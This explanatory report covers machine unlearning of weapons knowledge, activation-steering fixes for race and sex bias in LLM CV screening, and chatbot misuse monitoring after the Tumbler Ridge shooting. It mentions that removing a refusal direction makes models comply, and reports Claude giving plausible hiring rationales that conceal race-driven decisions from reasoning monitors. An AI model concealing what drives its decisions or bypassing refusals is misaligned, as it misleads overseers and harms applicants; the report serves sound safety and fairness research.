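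$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $x_f$ is a passage of dangerous text with $L_f$ tokens, and $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the list of activations for token $t$ at one chosen layer. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction of length 1, fixed at the start, and the number $c$ sets how far along it to push. The loss is the average squared distance between the activations and this meaningless target. The second part, the retain loss, uses harmless passages $x_r$ with $L_r$ tokens:

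$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \rVert^2\right]$$

$M_{\text{frozen}}$ is an untouched copy of the original model, so this part grows if the model starts to process ordinary text differently. The total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the harmless text matters.

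Suppose each list had only two numbers, $\mathbf{u}$ was (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ was 10, which makes the target (6, 8). A dangerous token with activations (1, 2) adds $5^2 + 6^2 = 61$. A harmless token with activations (3, 2), compared with (3, 1) in the frozen copy, adds 1 before weighting. If $\alpha$ is 100, the total is $61 + 100 \times 1 = 161$. Training lowers the total by pushing the first token's activations towards (6, 8) and the second's back to (3, 1).

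Li and colleagues used biology papers and hacking material from the code-sharing site GitHub as the dangerous text, and Wikipedia articles as the harmless text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. Guessing would score 25%. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
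| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The small changes in the last column don't reflect a serious side effect. Zephyr-7B kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which medical students and network administrators need. Li and colleagues suggested giving the original model to approved users, such as virologists, much as Anthropic now offers Mythos to vetted organisations. They didn't try to remove knowledge of chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the damage.

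The fall in the biology scores is also hard to interpret. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that choosing the longest answer to every WMDP biology question scores 46%. The models treated with RMU therefore did worse than a person could do without knowing any biology. Perhaps they didn't use this shortcut, but RMU may also have disrupted their ability to handle such questions at all. When Li and colleagues tested one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt on the treated Yi model, it produced gibberish. This is acceptable if the aim is to deny help to a terrorist, but it would fail the privacy test, because a model that had never read a virology paper would normally answer in ordinary sentences, even if it got the facts wrong.

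Researchers have often recovered knowledge that unlearning methods had suppressed. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) describes existing methods as often hiding malicious knowledge instead of erasing it.

### Filtering the training data

A more reliable approach is to keep dangerous text out of the training data. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues, who included staff of the UK AI Security Institute, trained several language models from scratch. They made a list of suspicious terms and flagged every document that contained at least two. Their strictest filter removed every flagged document, about one in twelve of the total. In a milder version, they used a small language model to check the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

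The filtered models scored far lower than unfiltered ones on WMDP's biology questions and about the same on unrelated subjects. They resisted deliberate attempts to restore the missing knowledge more than ten times as well as models treated after training. However, the models had only 6.9 billion parameters, and WMDP measures related knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in their input, so filtering offers less protection when a model has access to a search engine.

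In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single tokens from the training data rather than whole documents, because a harmless article may contain one dangerous sentence. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for weapons knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did no better on medical text than an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, although their largest model was far smaller than frontier models.

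Some researchers had worried that a model needs to know about a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did. Filtering out toxic language has worked less well in experiments, and some models trained on cleaner text were easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. If they are right, filtering is more useful to people worried about bioweapons than to those worried about abusive chatbots.

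Most frontier developers already do some basic filtering, according to Rathi and Radford. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who had publicly mentioned filtering gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how careful the filtering is.

Filtering hasn't made unlearning obsolete. *ConceptGuard* (2026) argues for continued work on removal after training because dangerous material can enter when someone else trains the model further, and because filtering out a subject also removes its harmless uses. It calls unlearning "a candidate, not a settled solution". *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) describes removing data before training as effective but prohibitively expensive. This is true for anyone who would have to train a new model just to remove one subject, but filtering adds very little cost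 for a developer who is about to train one anyway.

Other researchers are combining the two approaches. In gradient routing, the developer steers what the model learns about a dangerous subject into one part of the network during training, and can then remove that part. Like Bourtoule and colleagues' shards, this method confines an influence in advance so that the developer can remove it later. Another method is to apply an unlearning technique to a model and then train a new model to imitate it, in the hope that the new model learns only what the first one still shows.

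### Why the two aims differ

More than 30 computer scientists, lawyers and policy specialists, including two of the inventors of the shard method, wrote *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. The paper distinguishes removing data, so that it has no effect on the model, from suppressing content, so that it doesn't appear in the model's output. Most unlearning methods for language models suppress content.

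Removing information from a model's training data doesn't guarantee that the model won't produce it. Bogen and colleagues describe a model that has learned enough about phone numbers to produce a particular person's number by chance, even after the company has removed every copy of it from the training data. More seriously, a model might guess someone's health from their age and address because it has learned about similar people. They also mention an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, which could still draw Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's holiday photographs from Disney World.

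This may not matter to the applicant. If she objected to the company using her CV without permission, the company has met her objection once the CV no longer affects the model. She may not mind that the model can still make a fair guess at her salary from other people's CVs, provided those people agreed to the use of their data. But a model that can still work out how to make a toxin from other sources defeats the purpose of WMDP. Bogen and colleagues observe that a student could derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry course. Deleting documents can't remove that ability unless the model also loses high-school chemistry, which nobody would want.

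| | Erasing a person's data | Removing dangerous knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Particular records | An ability, whatever its source |
| When the target becomes known | Usually after training, when the person asks | Often before training |
| Successful result | A model that could have come from training without the records | A model that can't help with a weapon |
| The model infers the same thing from other data | May be acceptable | Failure |
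| The model still has the information but never reveals it | May break the law | Acceptable if nobody can get it out |

Privacy law covers more than deleting the original data. In 2019 the EU's highest court accepted that Google could meet some requests by hiding results from people searching in the EU, without necessarily deleting the underlying data. California's privacy regulators also treat an inference about a consumer as personal information if a company uses it to build a profile. A privacy officer might therefore need removal for one request and suppression for the next. Suppression can create another problem, because a filter that blocks someone's phone number has to keep a copy of the number.

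Even perfect removal would not prevent every misuse. Someone with an incomplete recipe might need only one ordinary fact about a chemical reaction, and no unlearning method can distinguish that person from a student. Bogen and colleagues conclude that policymakers should ask for reasonable efforts suited to a particular law, and should not expect a model that can do everything except one forbidden thing.

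### What each field gained

Existential-risk researchers took an established problem, and a way to describe it, from privacy research. Li and colleagues' "forget" and "retain" texts correspond to the records that a privacy engineer wants to delete and keep. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that separate fields can reinvent each other's tools without citing them, but here the existential-risk researchers cited the earlier work. The most dependable method they have found so far is also close to the privacy researchers' oldest one, which is to train a model without the data. Existential-risk researchers can use it more easily because they know before training that they don't want the model to learn about nerve agents, whereas the applicant asks for deletion after the model has been trained.

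The benefit to privacy is harder to measure. Both fields now share methods and tests. For example, *UnlearningSoup* (2026) tests one technique on WMDP and on a model's memory of Harry Potter books and BBC news articles. Its WMDP test still uses Zephyr-7B, a small model from 2023, so a good score there is only weak evidence that the technique would work on a frontier model.

Privacy regulators probably gain most from evidence that removal has failed. If researchers can recover virology knowledge that was supposedly removed from a model, regulators have the same reason to doubt a company's claim to have erased someone's medical history by the same method. Under the EDPB's approach, whether a model counts as anonymous depends partly on whether someone could extract personal data from it.

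The word "unlearning" is most misleading when people assume that a result for one purpose carries over to the other. A company could delete one virology paper to Bourtoule and colleagues' exact standard, and the model would retain nearly all its virology knowledge from the other papers. Conversely, a method like RMU might stop the CV tool's underlying model from repeating the applicant's address, but the company couldn't honestly tell her that her data no longer affected the model.

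## Reducing hiring bias with methods from alignment research

Existential-risk researchers borrowed unlearning from privacy research, but for hiring bias a method has moved the other way. Fairness researchers had a good test for unfair CV screening, and a promising remedy came from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend.

### Matched CVs and the four-fifths rule

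The test is older than language models. Researchers send employers pairs of applications that differ only in a sign of race or sex, usually the name, and count the replies. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. CVs with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan's *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). In a later experiment with about 83,000 applications to large American companies, the gap was roughly two percentage points.

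Suppose a researcher gives a CV-screening tool 200 CVs, each once with a typically White name and once with a typically Black one:

| Result | CVs |
|---|---|
| Both versions get an interview | 40 |
| Only the White version does | 20 |
| Only the Black version does | 5 |
| Neither does | 135 |

The White versions get 60 interviews (30%) and the Black versions 45 (22.5%), a gap of 7.5 points. The evidence of bias comes from the 25 CVs where only one version got an interview, which was the White version for 20 and the Black version for 5. If names made no difference, those 25 should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance in about one in 200 tests.

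American regulators have traditionally looked at the ratio of selection rates instead of the gap between them. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), they generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". Here the ratio is 22.5/30, or 75%, so the tool fails the test. If the rates were 90% and 82.5%, the gap would be the same but the ratio would be 92%, and the tool would pass.

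An employer can satisfy the rule but fail a matched test, or the reverse, because employers apply the rule to real applicants, whose qualifications may differ between groups, while a matched test holds qualifications equal.

*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) warns that language models' answers also depend on the wording of the prompt and the order of the candidates, and cites an audit in which order effects were about as large as the demographic ones. A gap of a point or two in a single test is therefore weak evidence of bias.

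### Karvonen and Marks's experiment

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks ran matched tests on real CVs from IT workers. Marks works at Anthropic, and Karvonen is an independent researcher who had a grant from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

The researchers started with 120 CVs and usually dropped nine very long ones. They used names and pronouns to make each applicant appear Black or White, and male or female. They tested GPT-4o, two versions of Claude, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four models with downloadable weights: Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B, Gemma-3 27B and Mistral Small 24B.

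Every prompt included one of four instructions to be fair: a short reminder that discrimination is illegal, an emphatic warning against favouring or penalising any group, a request that the model check its assumptions, or a long statement about equal opportunity. Earlier researchers had found that such instructions nearly eliminated bias, and they did so here too in simple prompts.

Karvonen and Marks then added details that an employer might include, such as Meta's name, the job's location and a description of company culture from Meta's careers page. The table shows the gap in interview rates in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers mean Black candidates had a higher interview rate.

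| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's details | With Meta's details and the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |

Whenever a clear bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gender gap was usually smaller. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they could answer only "yes" or "no". This racial gap mostly disappeared when the models wrote a short explanation first, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

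The four-fifths rule gives rather odd results for some of these tests. With the legal reminder, Claude interviewed 64.2% of Black candidates and 52.9% of White ones. That 11-point gap passes because the ratio of the two rates is 82%, just above the rule's 80% threshold. In one of the selective tests, GPT-4o interviewed 12.6% of Black candidates and 6.3% of White ones. That gap is only about 6 points, but it fails because White candidates were half as likely to get an interview.

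Nobody has fully explained why the instructions stopped working. Karvonen and Marks suspected the passages about diversity on Meta's page, but deleting those passages barely changed the size of the bias. The bias also appeared with text from Palantir's careers page and a job in Texas. The instructions weren't too vague either, since one of them explicitly forbade positive discrimination. The best general explanation is probably that an instruction is only one part of the prompt, and its effect depends on the rest of the text. An employer who tests an instruction on short prompts can't assume it will work in longer ones.

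These prompts were still less realistic than the paper's title suggests. They included a lot about Meta's values but almost nothing about the job's requirements.

### The remedy

Karvonen and Marks stopped relying on instructions and changed the model's activations. The unlearning method RMU also targets activations, but it does so by retraining the model. This remedy leaves the parameters alone and works while the model is running. For race, the steps are:

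1. Give the model invented descriptions of Black and White people facing decisions such as a loan application, and average the activations for each group at every layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction that tracks race. Adjust it for how much each number normally varies, then scale it to length 1.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. When the model reads a real CV, move the activations for every token to the midpoint, at every layer.

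The procedure for sex is the same. For a single direction, the last step is

$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u} - b)\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is the list of activations, $\mathbf{u}$ is the direction and $b$ is the midpoint.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, $\mathbf{u}$ was (0.8, 0.6) and $b$ was 4. The White version of a CV produces (5, 5), which is 7 units along the direction because $0.8 \times 5 + 0.6 \times 5 = 7$. This is 3 more than $b$, so the edit subtracts 3 × (0.8, 0.6) and leaves (2.6, 3.2). The Black version produces (0.2, 1.4), which is 1 unit along the direction, so the edit adds 3 × (0.8, 0.6) and also gets (2.6, 3.2). The model can no longer distinguish the two versions because their lists are identical. In a real model the lists have thousands of numbers, and other directions may still contain some information about race.

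The technique comes from research on how models refuse harmful requests. Alignment researchers found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations, and that removing this direction makes the model comply. Karvonen and Marks used a gentler version because setting the race and sex directions to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

As the table shows, the average racial gap fell below one point in all four models. Before the edit, Mistral Small failed the four-fifths rule on race under three of the four instructions, and Gemma-3 12B failed it under one. After the edit, both models passed under all four.

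The abstract's claim that bias was "always below 2.5%" is true only of averages over the four instructions. With the instruction to check assumptions, the edited Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points.

The edit also worked when Karvonen and Marks removed the names and instead mentioned an alumni network at a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. Mistral Small favoured the Black colleges' alumni by 7.6 points on average without the edit, and the mostly White colleges' alumni by about one point with it. Since the directions came from unrelated text, the edit seems to affect how the model represents race and not only how it responds to particular names.

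Most models lost little general knowledge. Scores on MMLU fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

The edit also changed how many people got interviews, which is a less obvious drawback. Gemma-3 12B's overall interview rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but with the legal reminder the rate rose for both groups, from 43% to 72% for White candidates and from 56% to 73% for Black candidates. Removing a preference shouldn't raise both rates so much. With the same instruction, Mistral Small's rates became nearly equal almost entirely because it rejected more Black candidates, whose interview rate fell from 44% to 27%. An employer would need to recheck the tool's standards after applying the edit.

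The remedy requires access to a model's activations, so an employer that uses GPT-4o would need OpenAI to apply it, and Karvonen and Marks couldn't test it on the commercial models. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) describes interpretability methods as newer and less widely adopted than other ways of reducing bias.

### The models' written reasoning

Karvonen and Marks also checked whether the models' explanations revealed the bias. A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o found no explanation that mentioned race or sex. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which had learned to reason in writing before answering. In a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points, its decision on 63 CVs depended on the applicant's apparent race or sex, but it never mentioned either as a reason.

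In one case, the applicant had about 20 years of military IT experience. Claude recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams", describing the skills as transferable. It rejected the same CV under the name "Todd Baker", explaining that the mostly military experience might not put him in the top tier. Either explanation would look reasonable to a recruiter who saw only one version.

This matters to alignment researchers because many hope to catch a dangerous model by reading its reasoning. If a model can leave out something that changes its decision, a monitor that reads only the reasoning will miss it. But screening a CV is easy enough that a model can decide without writing anything down. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that written reasoning may be a more accurate guide on harder tasks, where a model needs to work step by step. Their result is a good reason not to rely on written reasoning alone,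 but it doesn't show that monitoring would fail on harder tasks.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) reused the CVs in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They had one language model suggest possible biases and then tested for them in seven others. They called a bias unverbalised if the model cited the relevant factor in at most 30% of the decisions that the factor changed. The unverbalised race and sex biases in hiring again favoured Black and female candidates, by about 3 to 5 points. However, some models cited race or sex too often for the bias to count as unverbalised, whereas Karvonen and Marks found no mention of either. The method also found that one model preferred candidates who spoke Spanish, a bias that nobody had specified in advance.

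A model that makes fair decisions may still retain a usable signal of race. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), two Bank of England researchers funded partly by a computing grant for AI safety research, tested models on matched mortgage applications. The models approved Black and White applicants at similar rates, but strengthening an internal signal of race could reverse their decisions. This shows a vulnerability rather than actual discrimination, since an ordinary bank might never trigger it. The researchers recommend testing a model's internals as well as its decisions.

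### Evidence from other models

Gao and colleagues gave 14 models about 24,000 matched pairs each. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points, much as human employers had. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no clear racial gap. This is encouraging, but every model got the same short prompt, and Karvonen and Marks had found that models can look fair in simple prompts and biased in longer ones.

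Alignment training may cause some of the bias. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) reports tests of 29 models on 177 occupations. After alignment training, models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In ten models that Wang and colleagues could compare before and after this training, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew about fivefold and the penalty for disabled candidates more than doubled. Before the training, the models had barely taken account of qualifications either, so the training made them respond more strongly to almost everything in an application.

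An alignment technique is therefore correcting a problem that alignment training seems to have made worse. Karvonen and Marks's remedy covers only race and sex, so it probably wouldn't remove the penalty for disabled candidates.

The direction of the bias also varies. In Singapore, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that 18 models favoured CVs associated with Chinese and Caucasian men over those associated with Malay and Indian women. The CVs had no names, but the models could infer ethnicity from languages and sex from hobbies.

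In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries from CVs. Every model's estimates were about 1% to 3% higher for the male versions of the CVs. Part of the gap came from wording, because the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions used ones such as "empathetic". Even so, a company that tested only interview decisions could miss a pay bias against women.

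Gao, Wang, Arcuschin and their colleagues looked for bias but didn't test Karvonen and Marks's remedy, so the evidence that it works still comes mainly from tests of four fairly old models on one small set of IT workers' CVs.

### Objections from fairness research

The remedy assumes that a fair tool ignores race and sex. Suppose an employer requires five years of unbroken work, which 50 of 100 male applicants have but only 35 of 100 female applicants do, mostly because more of the women took parental leave. A tool that applies this requirement and ignores sex will select 50% of the men and 35% of the women for interviews. It passes the matched test but fails the four-fifths rule, because the women's selection rate is 70% of the men's.

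American law has a name for each idea of fairness. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, defines "disparate treatment" as intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, and "disparate impact" as an apparently neutral practice falling more heavily on one group. Wang and colleagues point out that US law also requires reasonable accommodation for disability, so treating a disabled applicant exactly like everyone else can itself be unfair.

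A defender of the remedy can reply that it removes a preference nobody chose. An employer who wants to help a disadvantaged group should do so openly and lawfully, such as through wider recruitment, and not through a hidden tendency that changes when someone pastes in a careers page. Gao and colleagues likewise argue that a bias in either direction violates equal treatment. This reply is good but incomplete, because the employer still has to decide whether five unbroken years are necessary.

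The US government is now moving away from disparate impact. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), including those containing the four-fifths rule, rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. Former agency leaders replied that the Supreme Court has long found the two kinds of claim compatible, according to Husch Blackwell, another law firm. The EEOC has since asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. But Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) says employers would still be liable for disparate impact without the guidelines, and experts in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (2026) advise employers to keep checking for it.

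Critics also object that a technical correction doesn't change where the employer advertises, what it requires of applicants or whether a CV is a good way to choose people. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites earlier scholars who argued that hiring bias is a social and legal problem as well as a technical one, and that companies often market automation as a cure for bias without the audits to support the claim. Companies could market a corrected model in the same way. A biased model is still worth fixing, but these objections are a reason to check the whole hiring process afterwards.

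Finally, rejected applicants need a way to contest a decision. Karvonen and Marks's findings strengthen this objection, because a right to an explanation would have given Todd Baker only a sensible paragraph about his military experience. Some applicants have gone to court instead. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

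The matched test could help here too. If a company kept the model, prompt and CV, an independent reviewer could change the applicant's name and run the model again. A different answer would be better evidence of bias than any explanation the model wrote, but the test wouldn't help someone excluded by an unfair job requirement.

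## Monitoring users' conversations for dangerous use

Company records can help an applicant who suspects a decision was biased, but someone who has told a chatbot about an illness or a violent fantasy may want the company to keep nothing. Developers say they must store some conversations, and sometimes have staff read them, to catch people who use AI to hurt others. Storing more conversations for longer makes misuse easier to find but a leak more damaging, which puts privacy specialists in direct conflict with people who work on security and catastrophic risk.

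### How developers look for misuse

A chatbot can refuse a dangerous request, but the refusal alone doesn't alert anyone at the company. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company also monitors conversations. Automated systems scan them first, using classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and tools that compare files with known illegal material. When a system flags something, trained staff read the surrounding conversation and look at the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. A banned user can appeal. OpenAI calls the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others.

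Most of what these systems look for, such as fraud and harassment, is far from catastrophic. California's law on frontier models sets the threshold at a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of several things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses some of the same wording. A school shooting would usually fall below this threshold. But a company often uses the same kinds of classifiers, reviewers and stored conversations to look for both kinds of threat, so a rule written for school shootings can also affect the search for bioweapons.

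The main reason to keep data is that a single message often reveals little. For example, a question about how a virus spreads looks like homework and usually is. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some serious risks "may only become visible across multiple interactions". To see such a pattern, someone has to keep the prompts, the answers and a record of which account they belong to.

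### A hypothetical billion conversations

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company handles a billion conversations, each with a different person, and 1,000 of those people are planning something dangerous. Its classifier flags 90% of the dangerous people and 0.1% of the innocent ones. Reviewers then escalate 80% of the dangerous cases they see and 1% of the innocent ones.

| Stage | Innocent people | Dangerous people | Innocent people for each dangerous one |
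|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 999,999,000 | 1,000 | About 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 999,999 | 900 | 1,111 |
| Passed on by reviewers | About 10,000 | 720 | 14 |

The classifier is right about 99.9% of innocent people and still flags more than a thousand of them for each dangerous person it catches. In general, with $N$ people, $D$ of them dangerous, a false-alarm rate $f$ and a detection rate $s$, the number of innocent people flagged for each real case caught is

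$$\frac{f\,(N - D)}{s\,D}$$

The company could make the classifier stricter about what it flags. If that cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01% and the detection rate to 60%, the ratio would fall from 1,111 to 167, but the classifier would miss 400 dangerous people at this stage instead of 100.

Human review is expensive at this scale. If the billion conversations take place in one day and each flag takes two minutes to review, the company needs about 4,200 reviewers working eight-hour shifts.

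The ratio also gets worse as dangerous people get rarer. With ten of them instead of 1,000, the original classifier would flag about 111,000 innocent people for each dangerous one it caught. This is a problem for catastrophic-risk specialists, who worry most about very rare events. However, few people discuss the specialised steps in making a weapon, so a classifier that looks only for those should raise far fewer false alarms than one that looks for violent language.

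False alarms may also affect some groups more than others. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that software for detecting hate speech was more likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African-American English. A company that checks only its overall false-alarm rate could miss a similar problem in its monitoring.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school before apparently killing herself, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*.

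OpenAI banned the Canadian school shooter from ChatGPT the June before her attack. In a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy explained that an automated system had detected the account and staff had then reviewed it, considering both a ban and a report to the police (O'Leary, 2026). They decided not to tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) adds that OpenAI had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities". ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that employees had discussed whether to alert the authorities.

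After the police named her, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account despite the ban, and it gave the details to investigators. O'Leary acknowledged that the company's system for detecting banned users who return had failed to find the second account.

The base-rate problem is a good reason not to report everyone a classifier flags, but it is a weaker defence of this decision. By the time staff were discussing whether to report the case to the police, it had passed the stages that remove most false alarms. In the invented example, there are 14 innocent people for each dangerous one at that point, compared with 1,111 earlier. Whether one useful police visit justifies 14 unnecessary ones depends on what the police do when they arrive. Nobody can know whether a report in June would have prevented an attack eight months later.

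OpenAI had started to loosen its criteria before the shooting. Under the newer rules, reviewers can identify a possible imminent risk even if a user doesn't mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI found the same account today, it would report it. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks on the thresholds for flagging. BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say* reports that OpenAI agreed to include Canadian experts in the office that assesses threats.

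Sam Altman later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW. Victims' families have sued. In September, The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) covered the reaction to an article describing what ChatGPT had allegedly told the shooter about violence. If that article is accurate, the chatbot's answers were also a failure, and better reporting to the police wouldn't have fixed them.

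### Canada's bill

The federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. Its best-known provision would stop children under 16 from having social media accounts, but it also covers large chatbot services. Under the text published by the Parliament of Canada, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves or seriously injure someone else, and then direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) calls this "almost certainly a direct response" to the shooting.

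The bill would require a new Digital Safety Commission to publish guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but it does not order companies to do so. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This test is looser than OpenAI's because it doesn't require the harm to be imminent. Companies would also have to disclose any criteria they use for notifying police and how often they do so, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. Regulators could then at least compare similar companies and ask why one made, say, 5,000 reports a year and another made 12.

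The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but wanted more. The bill isn't law yet. By 5 December 2026, a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

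### The case for privacy

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed the idea of contextual integrity, which separates privacy from secrecy. She argues that people share information all the time and object only when it travels in a way that breaks the norms of the setting. She describes a flow of information by who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms the sender passes it on. A patient who tells her doctor about her depression expects the doctor to tell a specialist if necessary. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, the information is the same but the recipient and the terms have changed, and the patient has been wronged even if the employer does nothing with it.

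People disagree about which setting's norms should apply to chatbots, and the same person might use one as both a diary and a search engine. If a chatbot is like a diary, a stranger who reads the conversation is intruding. If it is more like a therapist, warning the police may be acceptable under those norms, since many American states require or allow therapists to act when a patient threatens someone. But a therapist has training, knows the patient and can explain the limits of confidentiality at the first appointment, while a person reviewing chatbot conversations has only a transcript and perhaps a few minutes to read it.

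In 2022 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor criticised a proposal that could have made messaging services scan private chats for child abuse material. They warned that it could lead to indiscriminate scanning of almost everyone's messages. Chatbots differ because the company's software has to process each message to answer it, so the objection applies more strongly to storing the conversation afterwards and letting people read it.

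Stored data also gets used for other purposes. In 2025 a court hearing a copyright case in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, though the users affected had nothing to do with the dispute. The order lasted for months.

One reason not to rely on company promises is a Canadian inquiry into the personal data OpenAI collected for training. *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation* (Dufresne, 2026) announced the results in May 2026. The federal commissioner's office ran the inquiry with regulators from Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, and BetaKit reports that all four found violations of privacy law. The inquiry didn't examine reports to the police, but the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada used it to call for stronger laws.

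Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, which campaigns against C-34, makes the civil-liberties argument in Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions*. Because the bill combines vague duties with penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, he expects companies to watch more conversations and, to be safe, report harmless ones to the police. The police could then see private messages that they would normally need a judge's permission to read. He also expects users to stop asking about terrorism, crime or mental illness, even for good reasons.

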